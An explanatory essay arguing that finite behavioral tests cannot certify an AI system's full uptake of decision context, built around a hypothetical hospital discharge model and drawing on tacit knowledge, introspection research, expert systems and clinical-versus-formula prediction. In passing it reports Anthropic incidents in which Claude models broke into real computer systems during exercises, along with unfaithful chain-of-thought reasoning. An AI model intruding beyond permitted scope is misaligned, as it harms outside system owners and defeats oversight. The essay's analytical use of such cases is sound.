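# Why finite behavioral tests cannot certify that an AI system takes in the full context of a human decision

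## Decision context, uptake and certification

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems judge them largely by testing. They give a system a set of cases, observe what it does, and infer how it will behave in use. When the system makes or advises on a decision that a person used to make, they would often like the tests to show that it overlooks nothing a competent person would have weighed. There is an argument, with roots in the philosophy of knowledge and early criticism of AI, that no finite set of tests can show this, because people make decisions based on circumstances that nobody can list in full. Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what its terms mean, which an invented example helps to clarify.

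In a hypothetical hospital, a model reads each patient's electronic record every morning and recommends who can go home. It recommends discharge for a 78-year-old man who uses a walking frame and whose temperature, blood results and medication are all in order. The nurse keeps him in because he lives on the fourth floor and the lift in his building is broken.

### Context, relevance and uptake

The *decision context* is everything about a situation that could change what a competent person would decide in it. A *contextual factor* is one such circumstance, here the broken lift. Medicine has similar terms. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, use "contextual factors" for the life circumstances and behaviour that bear on a patient's care, and "contextual errors" for care plans that fail to address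 them. In one of their examples, a diabetic patient's blood sugar is out of control because failing eyesight makes it hard to draw up insulin, and the remedy is a prefilled syringe. They estimate that roughly 40 to 50% of patient presentations contain such factors, so the man on the fourth floor is not an unusual case. Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *On paper it was a surgical success*, use a definition of patient context that covers "all that is expressed outside of the boundaries of a patient's skin" and matters for planning care. Decision context is broader because it also includes what happens inside the patient's body.

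A factor is *relevant* in a case if changing it, with the rest held fixed, would change what a competent person decides. If the lift were repaired, the nurse would send the man home, so the lift is relevant. If it stayed broken but he moved to a ground-floor flat, it would no longer be relevant. Whether a factor is relevant therefore depends on the rest of the case. Moral particularists hold a similar view about reasons in general, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes as the "variable relevance" of features. Particularists also deny that moral thought depends on principles, a claim their opponents dispute. The definition here requires only that the same fact can matter for one patient and not for another.

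The definition can miss relevant factors when each is enough on its own to produce the decision. Suppose the man also has nobody to bring him food. Then neither repairing the lift nor finding him a helper would by itself change the nurse's decision, so the definition counts neither factor as relevant, although together they are the whole reason he stays. Problems like this are one reason philosophers have come to doubt every simple analysis of causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* records. The definition still works as a practical test, because a tester can supply the helper first and then vary the lift.

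"A competent person" also needs defining. Modderkolk and colleagues interviewed 18 hospital specialists in the Netherlands, all of whom thought context was important. Some mainly considered whether a patient could physically tolerate the treatment, while others also considered living conditions and social circumstances. Anyone testing the discharge model has to say whose judgement sets the standard, such as the hospital's senior discharge nurses.

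The tests are meant to detect *uptake*. A system shows uptake of a factor when its decision changes with that factor where it should, and does not change where it should not. To show uptake of the lift's condition, the discharge model would have to hold the man while the lift is broken and release him once it works. It would also have to release his ground-floor neighbour whether or not the lift works.

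The nearest published counterpart is the "tracking" condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to machines, so that if the relevant facts or the relevant human reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. They allow that in practice one may need to set a threshold for how reliable the match must be. They also require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, which is a further demand because a system might track every relevant reason without anyone being able to show it.

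### Three things that resemble uptake

A system needs a fact in its input before it can take it into account, and often the fact is not there. *Development and Validation of a Decision Tree Analysis Model* describes a real model that predicts which rehabilitation patients will go home, with an accuracy of 86.7%. Its developers list as a limitation that it leaves out patients' housing, the people they live with and the care those people can give. Hospital records do not reliably hold such facts either. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* notes that clinicians often do not assess how well a patient functions day to day, and often do not record it when they do. If nobody recorded that the lift is broken, the discharge model can respond to it only by asking. Language models do not always ask. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026),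 researchers cut off the second half of a user's last message, and some of the answers went ahead anyway. One gave a three-month plan for postpartum depression without noting that clinical details might be missing.

A system may ignore a relevant fact even when the record contains it. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash health questions together with patients' records. The records made the answers markedly more helpful, but in a small share of cases the model gave generic advice that ignored documented homelessness, food insecurity or money trouble. It recommended physical therapy as a main next step to a patient whose record showed that she had given it up because it "got expensive". Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, tested models on real clinical cases and attribute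 35 to 48% of the failures to not fitting medical knowledge to the particular patient. Supplying retrieved medical knowledge recovered much of the lost performance, so some of the apparent neglect of the patient may have been a lack of medical knowledge. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, extend the term "contextual error" to medical AI, where it covers outputs that look right on the record but are wrong because context was missing or misunderstood.

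Mentioning a fact is also different from acting on it. A discharge summary might note that the lift is out of order and still recommend discharge. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a small experiment using a question that had circulated online, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car must be there. In one condition, 7 of 20 answers noted that the car had to be at the car wash and 6 of 20 recommended driving, but only 2 did both. Five answers therefore mentioned the deciding fact without acting on it, and four recommended driving without mentioning it. Twenty answers to a single question are not enough to show how common this is.

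Work on chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, finds that this reasoning does not always match what influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model's reasoning can mention, in a final check, a cue that did not influence the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats the opposite case, in which a misleading hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, as typical of unfaithful reasoning.

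The stakes can be much higher than in the car wash example. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Researchers there re-ran one of the models from points partway through its incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the outside systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

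A decision can also be right by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Someone then noticed that it was using the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. A discharge model that held back every patient over 75 would be right about the man on the fourth floor in the same way. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models, which can correctly answer a question with a hidden catch by favouring the cautious option. A single correct answer doesn't show whether the model took the catch into account or is cautious about everything, so testers pair such a case with one where the catch is absent.

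### What a test might certify

In a *finite behavioral test*, testers give a system a limited set of cases and judge it only by what it outputs or does. For the discharge model, the test might compare the model's recommendations for 500 past patients with the decisions of a panel of senior nurses. To *certify* a claim with such a test is to use the results to justify the claim at a stated level of confidence. Testers might hope to certify at least three claims.

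The *universal claim* is that the system ignores no relevant factor in any case it will meet. For the hospital, this means that the model's recommendation will respond as the nurses' would to whatever turns out to matter about a future patient, such as a broken lift, a carers' strike, or a wife who went into hospital herself that morning. A single miss refutes the claim. Limiting it to factors that appear somewhere in the record sets a fairer standard, but the claim is still universal.

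The *rate claim* is that the system misses a relevant factor in at most a stated share of cases drawn from a stated distribution. For example, it might miss one in no more than 1% of discharges from these wards, as long as next year's patients resemble the ones in the test. A system can meet this standard and still send the man home to his stairs. The hospital studied in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Aid Discharge Processes* (Safavi, Khaniyev and colleagues, 2019) sent home about 31 surgical patients a day, so a 1% rate there would mean about 114 misses a year.

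The *list claim* is that the system responds properly to each factor on a written list, under the tested conditions. It does not cover factors left off the list. The hospital might list forty home circumstances, such as stairs without a working lift, and check that each one changes the recommendation when it should, in records laid out like those in the test. Safavi and colleagues ran a similar check. A team of doctors, nurses, case managers and therapists named events that can delay a discharge, and the developers kept those for which the hospital's database held data. For each patient, they switched off each candidate in turn and counted it as a barrier if the model's predicted chance of discharge went up. They identified 65 barriers, including "patient lacks social supports".

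### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument against certifying the universal claim runs as follows.

1. People rely on factors they cannot fully state.
2. The factors that may matter cannot be listed in advance.
3. A finite test covers only the cases it contains, and it deliberately varies only factors its makers thought of.
4. Nothing else known about the system guarantees that it treats untested factors as a person would.

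Therefore passing a finite behavioral test does not certify the universal claim.

Steps 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. Step 1 concerns what people can put into words. The nurse can mention the lift when a colleague asks, but may also have acted on something about the way the man got out of his chair that no nurse could describe. Step 2 concerns the world, and would hold even if nurses could describe everything they do, because nobody writing a checklist last year knew which lifts would break or what else would stop a recovered patient from getting home. The frame problem, which in its wide sense is the problem of how a reasoner decides what is relevant without examining everything, arises from the same open-endedness.

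In Safavi and colleagues' follow-up, 136 of 605 patients stayed longer than the model had predicted, 65 of them for no clinical reason. Some of the 65 had difficulties with the move home or to another facility, and in some cases the patient or family had asked for a longer stay. For 25 of them, neither the ward team nor a review of the record provided a reason. These cases show how hard it can be to establish, even afterwards, what a decision was based on. They do not show that the model missed something it should have caught, because some of the delays may have had no good reason.

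Step 3 is nearly true by definition, though the word "deliberately" matters. A test made of real patients picked at random will contain factors that nobody thought of, so sampling can support a claim about rates without a list of those factors. But no finite test contains every case. For example, Anthropic reports that before its incidents, its testers had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

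Most of the dispute is about step 4. Without it, the argument would rule out far too much, including certifying bridges, since no finite set of observations logically entails a claim about all future cases. Engineers can vouch for bridges they have not loaded in every possible way because they know a lot about steel. Examiners also rely on background knowledge when they test people. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) considers an AI system that passes the ordinary driving test. When a human passes, the examiner assumes a range of cognitive abilities that the test never touches, because human drivers normally have them. An AI that passes has shown that its outputs can match a competent driver's under controlled conditions, but the examiner has no comparable knowledge from which to infer the rest. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally how two systems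 can agree on every case in an evaluation and diverge without limit outside it.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion needs evidence about the AI system that plays the same role as the properties of steel in the bridge case and shared human nature in the learner driver case. That evidence might come from knowing how training shapes what a model responds to, or from inspecting the model's internal workings. It could in principle defeat step 4, but it would have to cover factors that nobody has named, because assurance about the named ones supports only the list claim. It would also come from outside the behavioral test, so the test alone would still not be enough for certification.

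None of this is evidence that any system lacks uptake. Suppose the discharge model's decisions would match the nurses' for every patient it will ever see. Its results on the 500 test cases could still be the same, and the four steps would still hold. To show that the model ignores something, a critic has to produce a specific case, such as a man with a walking frame whom the model discharges even though his record mentions the fourth floor and the broken lift.

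## Tacit knowledge: what people use but cannot fully state

Step 1 of the argument rests on *tacit knowledge*, which shows in what people do but which they cannot fully put into words. An example would be whatever the nurse noticed in how the man got out of his chair. Such knowledge is a practical problem for test-writers because they usually begin by asking competent people what they look for.

### Polanyi and Ryle

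The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can ride just as well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how he stays upright. Polanyi also gives the example of faces. Any description of a friend's face would fit millions of other people, yet we could tell the friend from all of them at a glance. The British police then kept a file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis worked in the same way. Students learn the symptoms from a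 textbook, but can't use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher.

His explanation is that we attend to some things by relying on others. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. We can say what we are attending to, but often not what we are relying on.

"Cannot tell" covers both things people could notice with help and things they could not. In one experiment that Polanyi describes, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked, though they could easily see the right ones once someone pointed them out. In another, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, even if someone had told them about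 it. Polanyi also accepts that researchers may find out how cyclists balance. His thesis is therefore about what skilled people can say, and it leaves open what others might discover about them. That is enough for step 1, which needs only that competent people leave things out when a test-writer asks.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacks the view that acting intelligently means first considering some rule or truth and then applying it. He imagines a good chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them on demand, but still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to use it. Applying a maxim is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required a further maxim about application, that one would need applying too,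 and so on without end, so at some point a person has to know how to apply a maxim without consulting another.

Ryle's regress shows that a list of rules cannot supply the skill of using them. Suppose the hospital's grading rubric for the discharge model has the line "takes account of home circumstances". A grader still has to see that a broken lift is a relevant home circumstance for a man with a walking frame but not for his ground-floor neighbour. The hospital could add a line about lifts, but then the grader would have to judge whether a stairlift counts. Ryle does allow that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* also cautions against using the regress to argue that mental states of grasping propositions make no difference to whether someone acts intelligently.

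### Which tacit knowledge could someone write down?

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi had used one term for several different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to be told. A ward nurse may know that the hospital pharmacy shuts early on Fridays and never mention it to the people designing the test, because she assumes they know. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. On a ward, it might include a sense of how much help people can decently expect from a neighbour.

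In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins says that relational and somatic knowledge can both become explicit in principle. Relational knowledge comes out bit by bit when people talk or work together, and science could describe what a cyclist's body does. Collective knowledge cannot become explicit "as far as we can foresee". He means that no series of small steps from present knowledge would make it explicit, though he adds that some genius may explain the social tomorrow. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

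Test-writers have trouble telling the kinds of tacit knowledge apart because they mostly occur together and, as Collins notes, feel the same to someone trying to learn them. When a panel of nurses runs out of things to say, nobody can tell whether another week of interviews would produce ten more factors or none. Some factors are missing from a rubric only because nobody asked the right question, so it would be a mistake to assume that every gap reflects knowledge people cannot state.

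### Asking people for their reasons

The best-known evidence on how well people report their reasons comes from small experiments in the 1970s. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everybody said no when asked whether it had affected their choice. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

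In the most informative experiment, women read a long file on a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects for intelligence, but between -0.31 and 0.14 for likeability, sympathy and flexibility. People who had never seen the file and guessed what such details would do were about as accurate on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons apply a shared theory of what would plausibly matter instead of looking inward. They are right where their culture or training has taught them what should matter.

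If that is correct, experts will be most reliable about the factors their profession already teaches, which a list compiled from interviews would probably include anyway. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would be especially poor at reporting the influence of context, of posture and tone of voice, and of things that failed to happen. Much of what a nurse might notice at a bedside falls into these categories. Interviews can also add factors that have no effect. In one study, students read a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact.

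This work has drawn serious objections. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also say that their studies don't show that people could never report accurately. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks take up an older criticism of the stockings study. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and switched whenever the new one was no worse, they would end up with the last pair. Quality would then be their actual reason, and position would matter only because it fixed the order of comparison. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, where nobody would say that the day of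 the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues similarly that sceptics test whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process, when introspection is about the process itself.

Another problem for step 1 is that it is about what moves *competent* people, and a competent judge of quality would not want to be influenced by the position of stockings on a table. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's striking cases are like this, so they don't directly show people using good reasons that they cannot state. They do show that interviews are an unreliable way to find out what moved someone.

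Later work has found more support for self-report. In "choice blindness" experiments, a researcher asks people which of two photographed faces they find more attractive, then secretly hands them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. In the original experiment, people missed about four-fifths of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated this in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, but for some choices they kept the photograph face down while a trained interviewer led the person back through the moment of choosing. People then noticed 80% of the swaps. The interview helped them remember their choice, but it is less clear whether the reasons they gave were the real ones, since someone can remember a face well and still be wrong about why they liked it.

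The strongest recent evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes such as size or nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid more for greater accuracy, were clearly worse at estimating that participant's weights. Nisbett and Wilson's claim that observers do just as well therefore does not hold, at least for choices like these.

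*People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021) suggests, as its title indicates, that how much people invent reasons depends on how strongly internal variables supported the decision. If so, both sets of findings could be correct. But Morris and colleagues also made the task easier by showing every participant the nine attributes and varying nothing else about the homes. Weighing nine given factors accurately is a different ability from thinking of a tenth. The study is encouraging for a hospital that wants nurses to say how much stairs matter, but it doesn't show whether the nurses would have thought of the lift.

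### What builders of expert systems found

AI researchers ran into this problem from the 1970s, when they built *expert systems*, programs that reasoned from a specialist's knowledge written as if-then rules. Knowledge engineers interviewed the specialists, turned their answers into rules, ran the program on cases and went back to the specialists with its mistakes. Getting the knowledge out of the specialists was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field at Stanford, called it the field's bottleneck.

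Attempts to write expertise down as rules sometimes worked well. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used several hundred rules for treating bacterial infections. In a blind comparison published in 1979, outside specialists judged its advice on ten meningitis cases at least as good as that of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. So a good deal of expertise in a narrow field can be written down, as one would expect from Collins's account of relational knowledge. But the rules could omit things no doctor would think to mention. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in 1984 that for a patient with cholera bacteria, MYCIN would presumably recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, and the patient would die of the disease before the drug had dealt with the bacteria.

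To get around the bottleneck, Randall Davis, also at Stanford, built TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let a doctor watch MYCIN reach a conclusion, object to it, trace the rules behind it and add the missing rule. Doctors who could not produce a complete set of rules in advance could often say what was wrong with a particular answer.

### Learning what nobody stated

A system that learns from examples may be able to take a factor into account even if no expert can state it. Expert systems mostly could not, because someone had to state a rule before it could go into the program. Training compares a system's outputs with the examples and adjusts a large set of internal numbers to reduce the mismatch. If a pattern in the inputs helps predict the right output, training can pick it up whether or not anybody has a name for it. Polanyi's favourite example of tacit knowledge was recognising a face.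 Phones now recognise their owners' faces, although no engineer has written down what distinguishes one owner from the next.

AI systems can learn judgements of quality in the same way. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do it, though nobody had stated what makes a backflip good. Developers have since used much the same method to train chatbots on people's preferences between answers.

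Collins concluded that neural networks can absorb practice, though not everything, according to *what is tacit knowledge?* (2021), a reader's notes on a chapter he published about two decades earlier. Language models now challenge his distinction. The rules of a language are a standard example of collective tacit knowledge, and models trained on text write fluently without anyone having spelled those rules out. Strictly, this doesn't refute him, because he held that nobody can foresee making collective knowledge *explicit*, and it still isn't explicit when it is spread across billions of numbers inside a model. But a machine can acquire at least some of it without anyone making it explicit first.

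A language model can learn things from its training examples that a person could not find by reading them. In a 2025 study, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists. Although the lists contained only numbers, the second model began to name owls as its favourite animal far more often. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, so it does not explain in general how expertise passes from people to machines.

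The objection therefore refutes the claim that a machine cannot learn a factor simply because it is tacit. But it does not show how much a particular system has learned. The way the man got out of his chair can't influence the discharge model if nobody recorded it. A factor that decided only three cases in ten years of records may be too rare for a model to learn. Models also learn whatever predicts their training examples, whether or not it is a good reason for the decision, which is how the image classifier in the wolf and husky case came to rely on snow. If tired nurses keep patients in more often at the end of a shift, a model trained on their decisions may learn that pattern too. The evidence on current models is mixed. In Sayres and colleagues' study, Gemini made good use of patients' records overall but missed some of the information in them.

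A model's learning also doesn't help the person writing the test. Even if the discharge model has absorbed everything the nurses know, the hospital still has to find that out, and its rubric contains only what someone managed to put into words. In one respect the hospital is worse off than the engineers who built MYCIN, because they could read their system's rules.

### Recognising a missed factor

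Graders can also go beyond a rubric. A senior nurse who would never have put lifts on a list can read the man's record, see the recommendation to send him home and object at once. Similarly, Polanyi's witnesses may be unable to describe a face, or even recognise it in a photograph, yet still pick the person out at an identification parade. The doctors who corrected MYCIN through TEIRESIAS worked this way too. A test that puts real cases in front of competent people can therefore catch factors its designers never thought of.

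Recognition can also fail. The people who accepted the wrong photograph had seen the right one moments before. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at spotting the policy they had stated than one that researchers had inferred statistically from their prescriptions. Spotting an error in one patient's case may be easier than recognising a general policy, but a hospital would want to check that its graders do it, for instance by slipping in some cases with a known mistake.

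Even a perfect grader can catch an error only if the case comes up and the relevant facts are in view. A nurse reading a record that omits the lift will approve the discharge, as the model did. If the record includes the lift, she will catch the error and the hospital can add lifts to its list, but only after a patient has already needed that check.

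## The human standard: how well people themselves use context

The hospital grades the discharge model against a panel of senior nurses, which makes sense only if the nurses use context well themselves. Nobody has certified them against the universal claim either. Researchers have compared human judgement with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have mostly done better. This matters because the universal claim is about what a competent person would have weighed, and real people may weigh much less than everything that matters.

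### The broken leg

The best-known defence of human judgement comes from a 1954 book by the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl, which mostly favoured formulas. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a certain man will go to the cinema each week. One week he breaks his femur and is put in a cast. Anyone who knows this should drop the formula's prediction, however good its record. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because too few people in its data had one to estimate the effect. A person doesn't need such data, because they know that a cast on the thigh makes it hard to go out.

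The broken lift is the same sort of case. It is too rare to be included in the model, but the nurse understands why it matters because she knows how hard stairs are to climb with a walking frame.

But Meehl's case shows only that a person can improve on a formula when the leg really is broken. Someone who is free to override the formula will also do so on other occasions, for reasons that seem just as good at the time. Suppose the formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and a judge overrides 50 of the 1,000. One override is for a real broken leg, and the other 49 are hunches unrelated to whether the formula is right. The judge corrects the broken-leg prediction and, by luck, about five of the formula's other mistakes, but also changes about 44 correct predictions to wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to about 86%. The judge improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides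 are correct.

### Judges against formulas

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Science* in 1989. By then, nearly 100 studies in the social sciences had compared formulas with human judges, and in almost all of them the formula did as well or better.

In one of their examples, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using each patient's profile on the MMPI, a long questionnaire that scores people on personality and symptom scales. A rule that added three of the scores, subtracted two others and compared the total with a cut-off classified 70% of the 861 patients correctly. The psychologists averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%. When judges could see the rule's answer for each patient, knew how accurate it was and were free to depart from it, they improved a little, but every one of them would still have done better by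 always following the rule.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that people who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions to it, so their overrides introduce more errors than they correct. They thought judges who overrode formulas more sparingly might gain an advantage, but nobody had tested this properly.

The psychologists in the MMPI study saw the same scores as the formula, so the study tested who combined them better. It did not test the advantage people are supposed to have, which is knowing facts that the formula doesn't. Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out that in some studies the judges had more information than the formula, such as an interview with the patient, and still failed to beat it. Those studies are stronger evidence against the judges, although an interview can also supply vivid details that mislead.

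A later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, suggests the gap is real but moderate. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than human judgment. The formulas did substantially better in only 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Comparisons like these allow only a few possible answers, use facts that somebody has already put into a form a formula can read, and measure average accuracy. If one cinema-goer in 1,000 has a broken leg in a given week, a judge who notices every one of them gains at most a tenth of a percentage point. A formula can therefore beat the judges overall and still make mistakes that any of them would have caught. The evidence on formulas shows that a system can go wrong less often than people do, but it does not support the universal claim.

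### Models of judges

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) modeled each of the same 29 psychologists by finding the weights on 11 MMPI scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses to fit the weights, so each model was based only on the psychologist's judgments. When he compared both with the diagnoses, the model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. The margins were small, with an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists, but they held up on new patients. Even when he fitted the models to only a seventh of the cases, 79% of them were more accurate than their psychologists on the rest.

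Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. They get tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days. A fitted formula keeps a psychologist's usual weighting of the scores and drops this variation. It also drops any skill that a weighted sum cannot express, such as knowing that two scores mean something special in combination. His equations separate the two effects. Departing from their own formulas lowered the typical psychologist's correlation by about 0.07, and whatever was valid in the departures raised it by a little under 0.05. So the psychologists had some skill that their formulas left out, but their inconsistency hurt their accuracy more than that skill helped it.

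The average of all 29 ratings of each patient predicted the diagnosis better than a model of a typical psychologist did. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a model of the average did no better, at 0.33. Averaging cancels much of the individual variation while keeping what the psychologists see in common. The hospital should therefore grade its model against the pooled decision of several nurses. If the model disagrees with a single nurse, the model may have missed a factor, or the nurse may have judged poorly that day.

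Pooling does not remove mistakes that all the nurses make. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce the error. He also thought that, where outcome data exist, people should focus on discovering new cues and let formulas combine them. A nurse who realises that lifts matter has discovered a new cue, but most comparisons of judges and formulas don't measure this ability because they fix the list of cues in advance.

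### Mixed results in newer reviews

More recent reviews are less one-sided. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms in criminal justice, reports that human predictions sometimes match those of algorithms and sometimes fall short. Judges have particular trouble with high-risk defendants and give too much weight to striking information, much as Dawes, Faust and Meehl would have expected. But in one study the review describes, the recommendations of the PSA, a risk score used in American bail decisions, misclassified more defendants than the judges did and produced more false alarms about reoffending. The review also warns that some laboratory studies overstate human accuracy by giving people immediate feedback and far tidier information than a judge gets.

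Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. In the meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, algorithms gave a low-risk classification to more than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide. They did no better than older risk scales. The meta-analysis did not compare the algorithms with clinicians, so it doesn't show that clinicians do any better, but it shows that a formula can predict poorly when the recorded facts are weak predictors.

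There is also some evidence that judgement does less harm when it is structured. In violence risk assessment, evaluators can review a fixed set of research-backed factors and then give their own overall rating. A Palo Alto University summary of meta-analyses published between 2011 and 2025 reports that this final judgement does not reduce accuracy. The fixed list may make evaluators less likely to see exceptions that are not there, although the summary does not test that explanation.

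### Testing for knowledge beyond the record

A person can predict less accurately than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two quantities, one recorded and one that only the expert can see. The algorithm uses the exact value of the recorded quantity, while the expert sees both quantities but only distinguishes high from low. The algorithm may predict far better, yet the expert's crude predictions contain information about the second quantity that no algorithm could get from the record. Comparing accuracy would miss this, so Alur and colleagues devised a different test.

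The test starts by assuming that, among patients with the same recorded features, the expert's prediction adds no information about the outcome. This assumption, which the data may refute, is the null hypothesis that prediction and outcome are *conditionally independent* given the record. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pair up patients whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
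2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the expert's errors in the swapped data. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
4. Work out in what share of the swapped versions the expert makes fewer errors than in the real data, settling ties at random. This share is, near enough, the p-value, the probability that an expert with no extra information would do this well by chance.

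If the expert knows only what is in the record, swapping the expert's predictions between patients with identical records should not systematically change their accuracy. If swapping nearly always makes the predictions less accurate, the expert was distinguishing between those patients using information missing from the record.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The recorded features were the nine that make up the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on blood tests, blood pressure, pulse and facts such as whether the patient fainted. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction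 of a bad outcome.

The doctors were less accurate than a simple rule. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the bad outcomes, while the doctors caught 99%.

The test nevertheless found strong evidence that the doctors knew something beyond the nine features. A pair can affect the result only if the doctors treated the two patients differently and the outcomes also differed. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine features, there were 44 such pairs, and the doctors chose correctly between the two patients in 42 of them. Without extra information, they would have been right in about 22. The p-value was below 0.001. No algorithm could reproduce this from the nine features alone. Alur and colleagues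 mention that a doctor might ask about blood-thinning drugs, which the score leaves out and the patient's electronic record may too.

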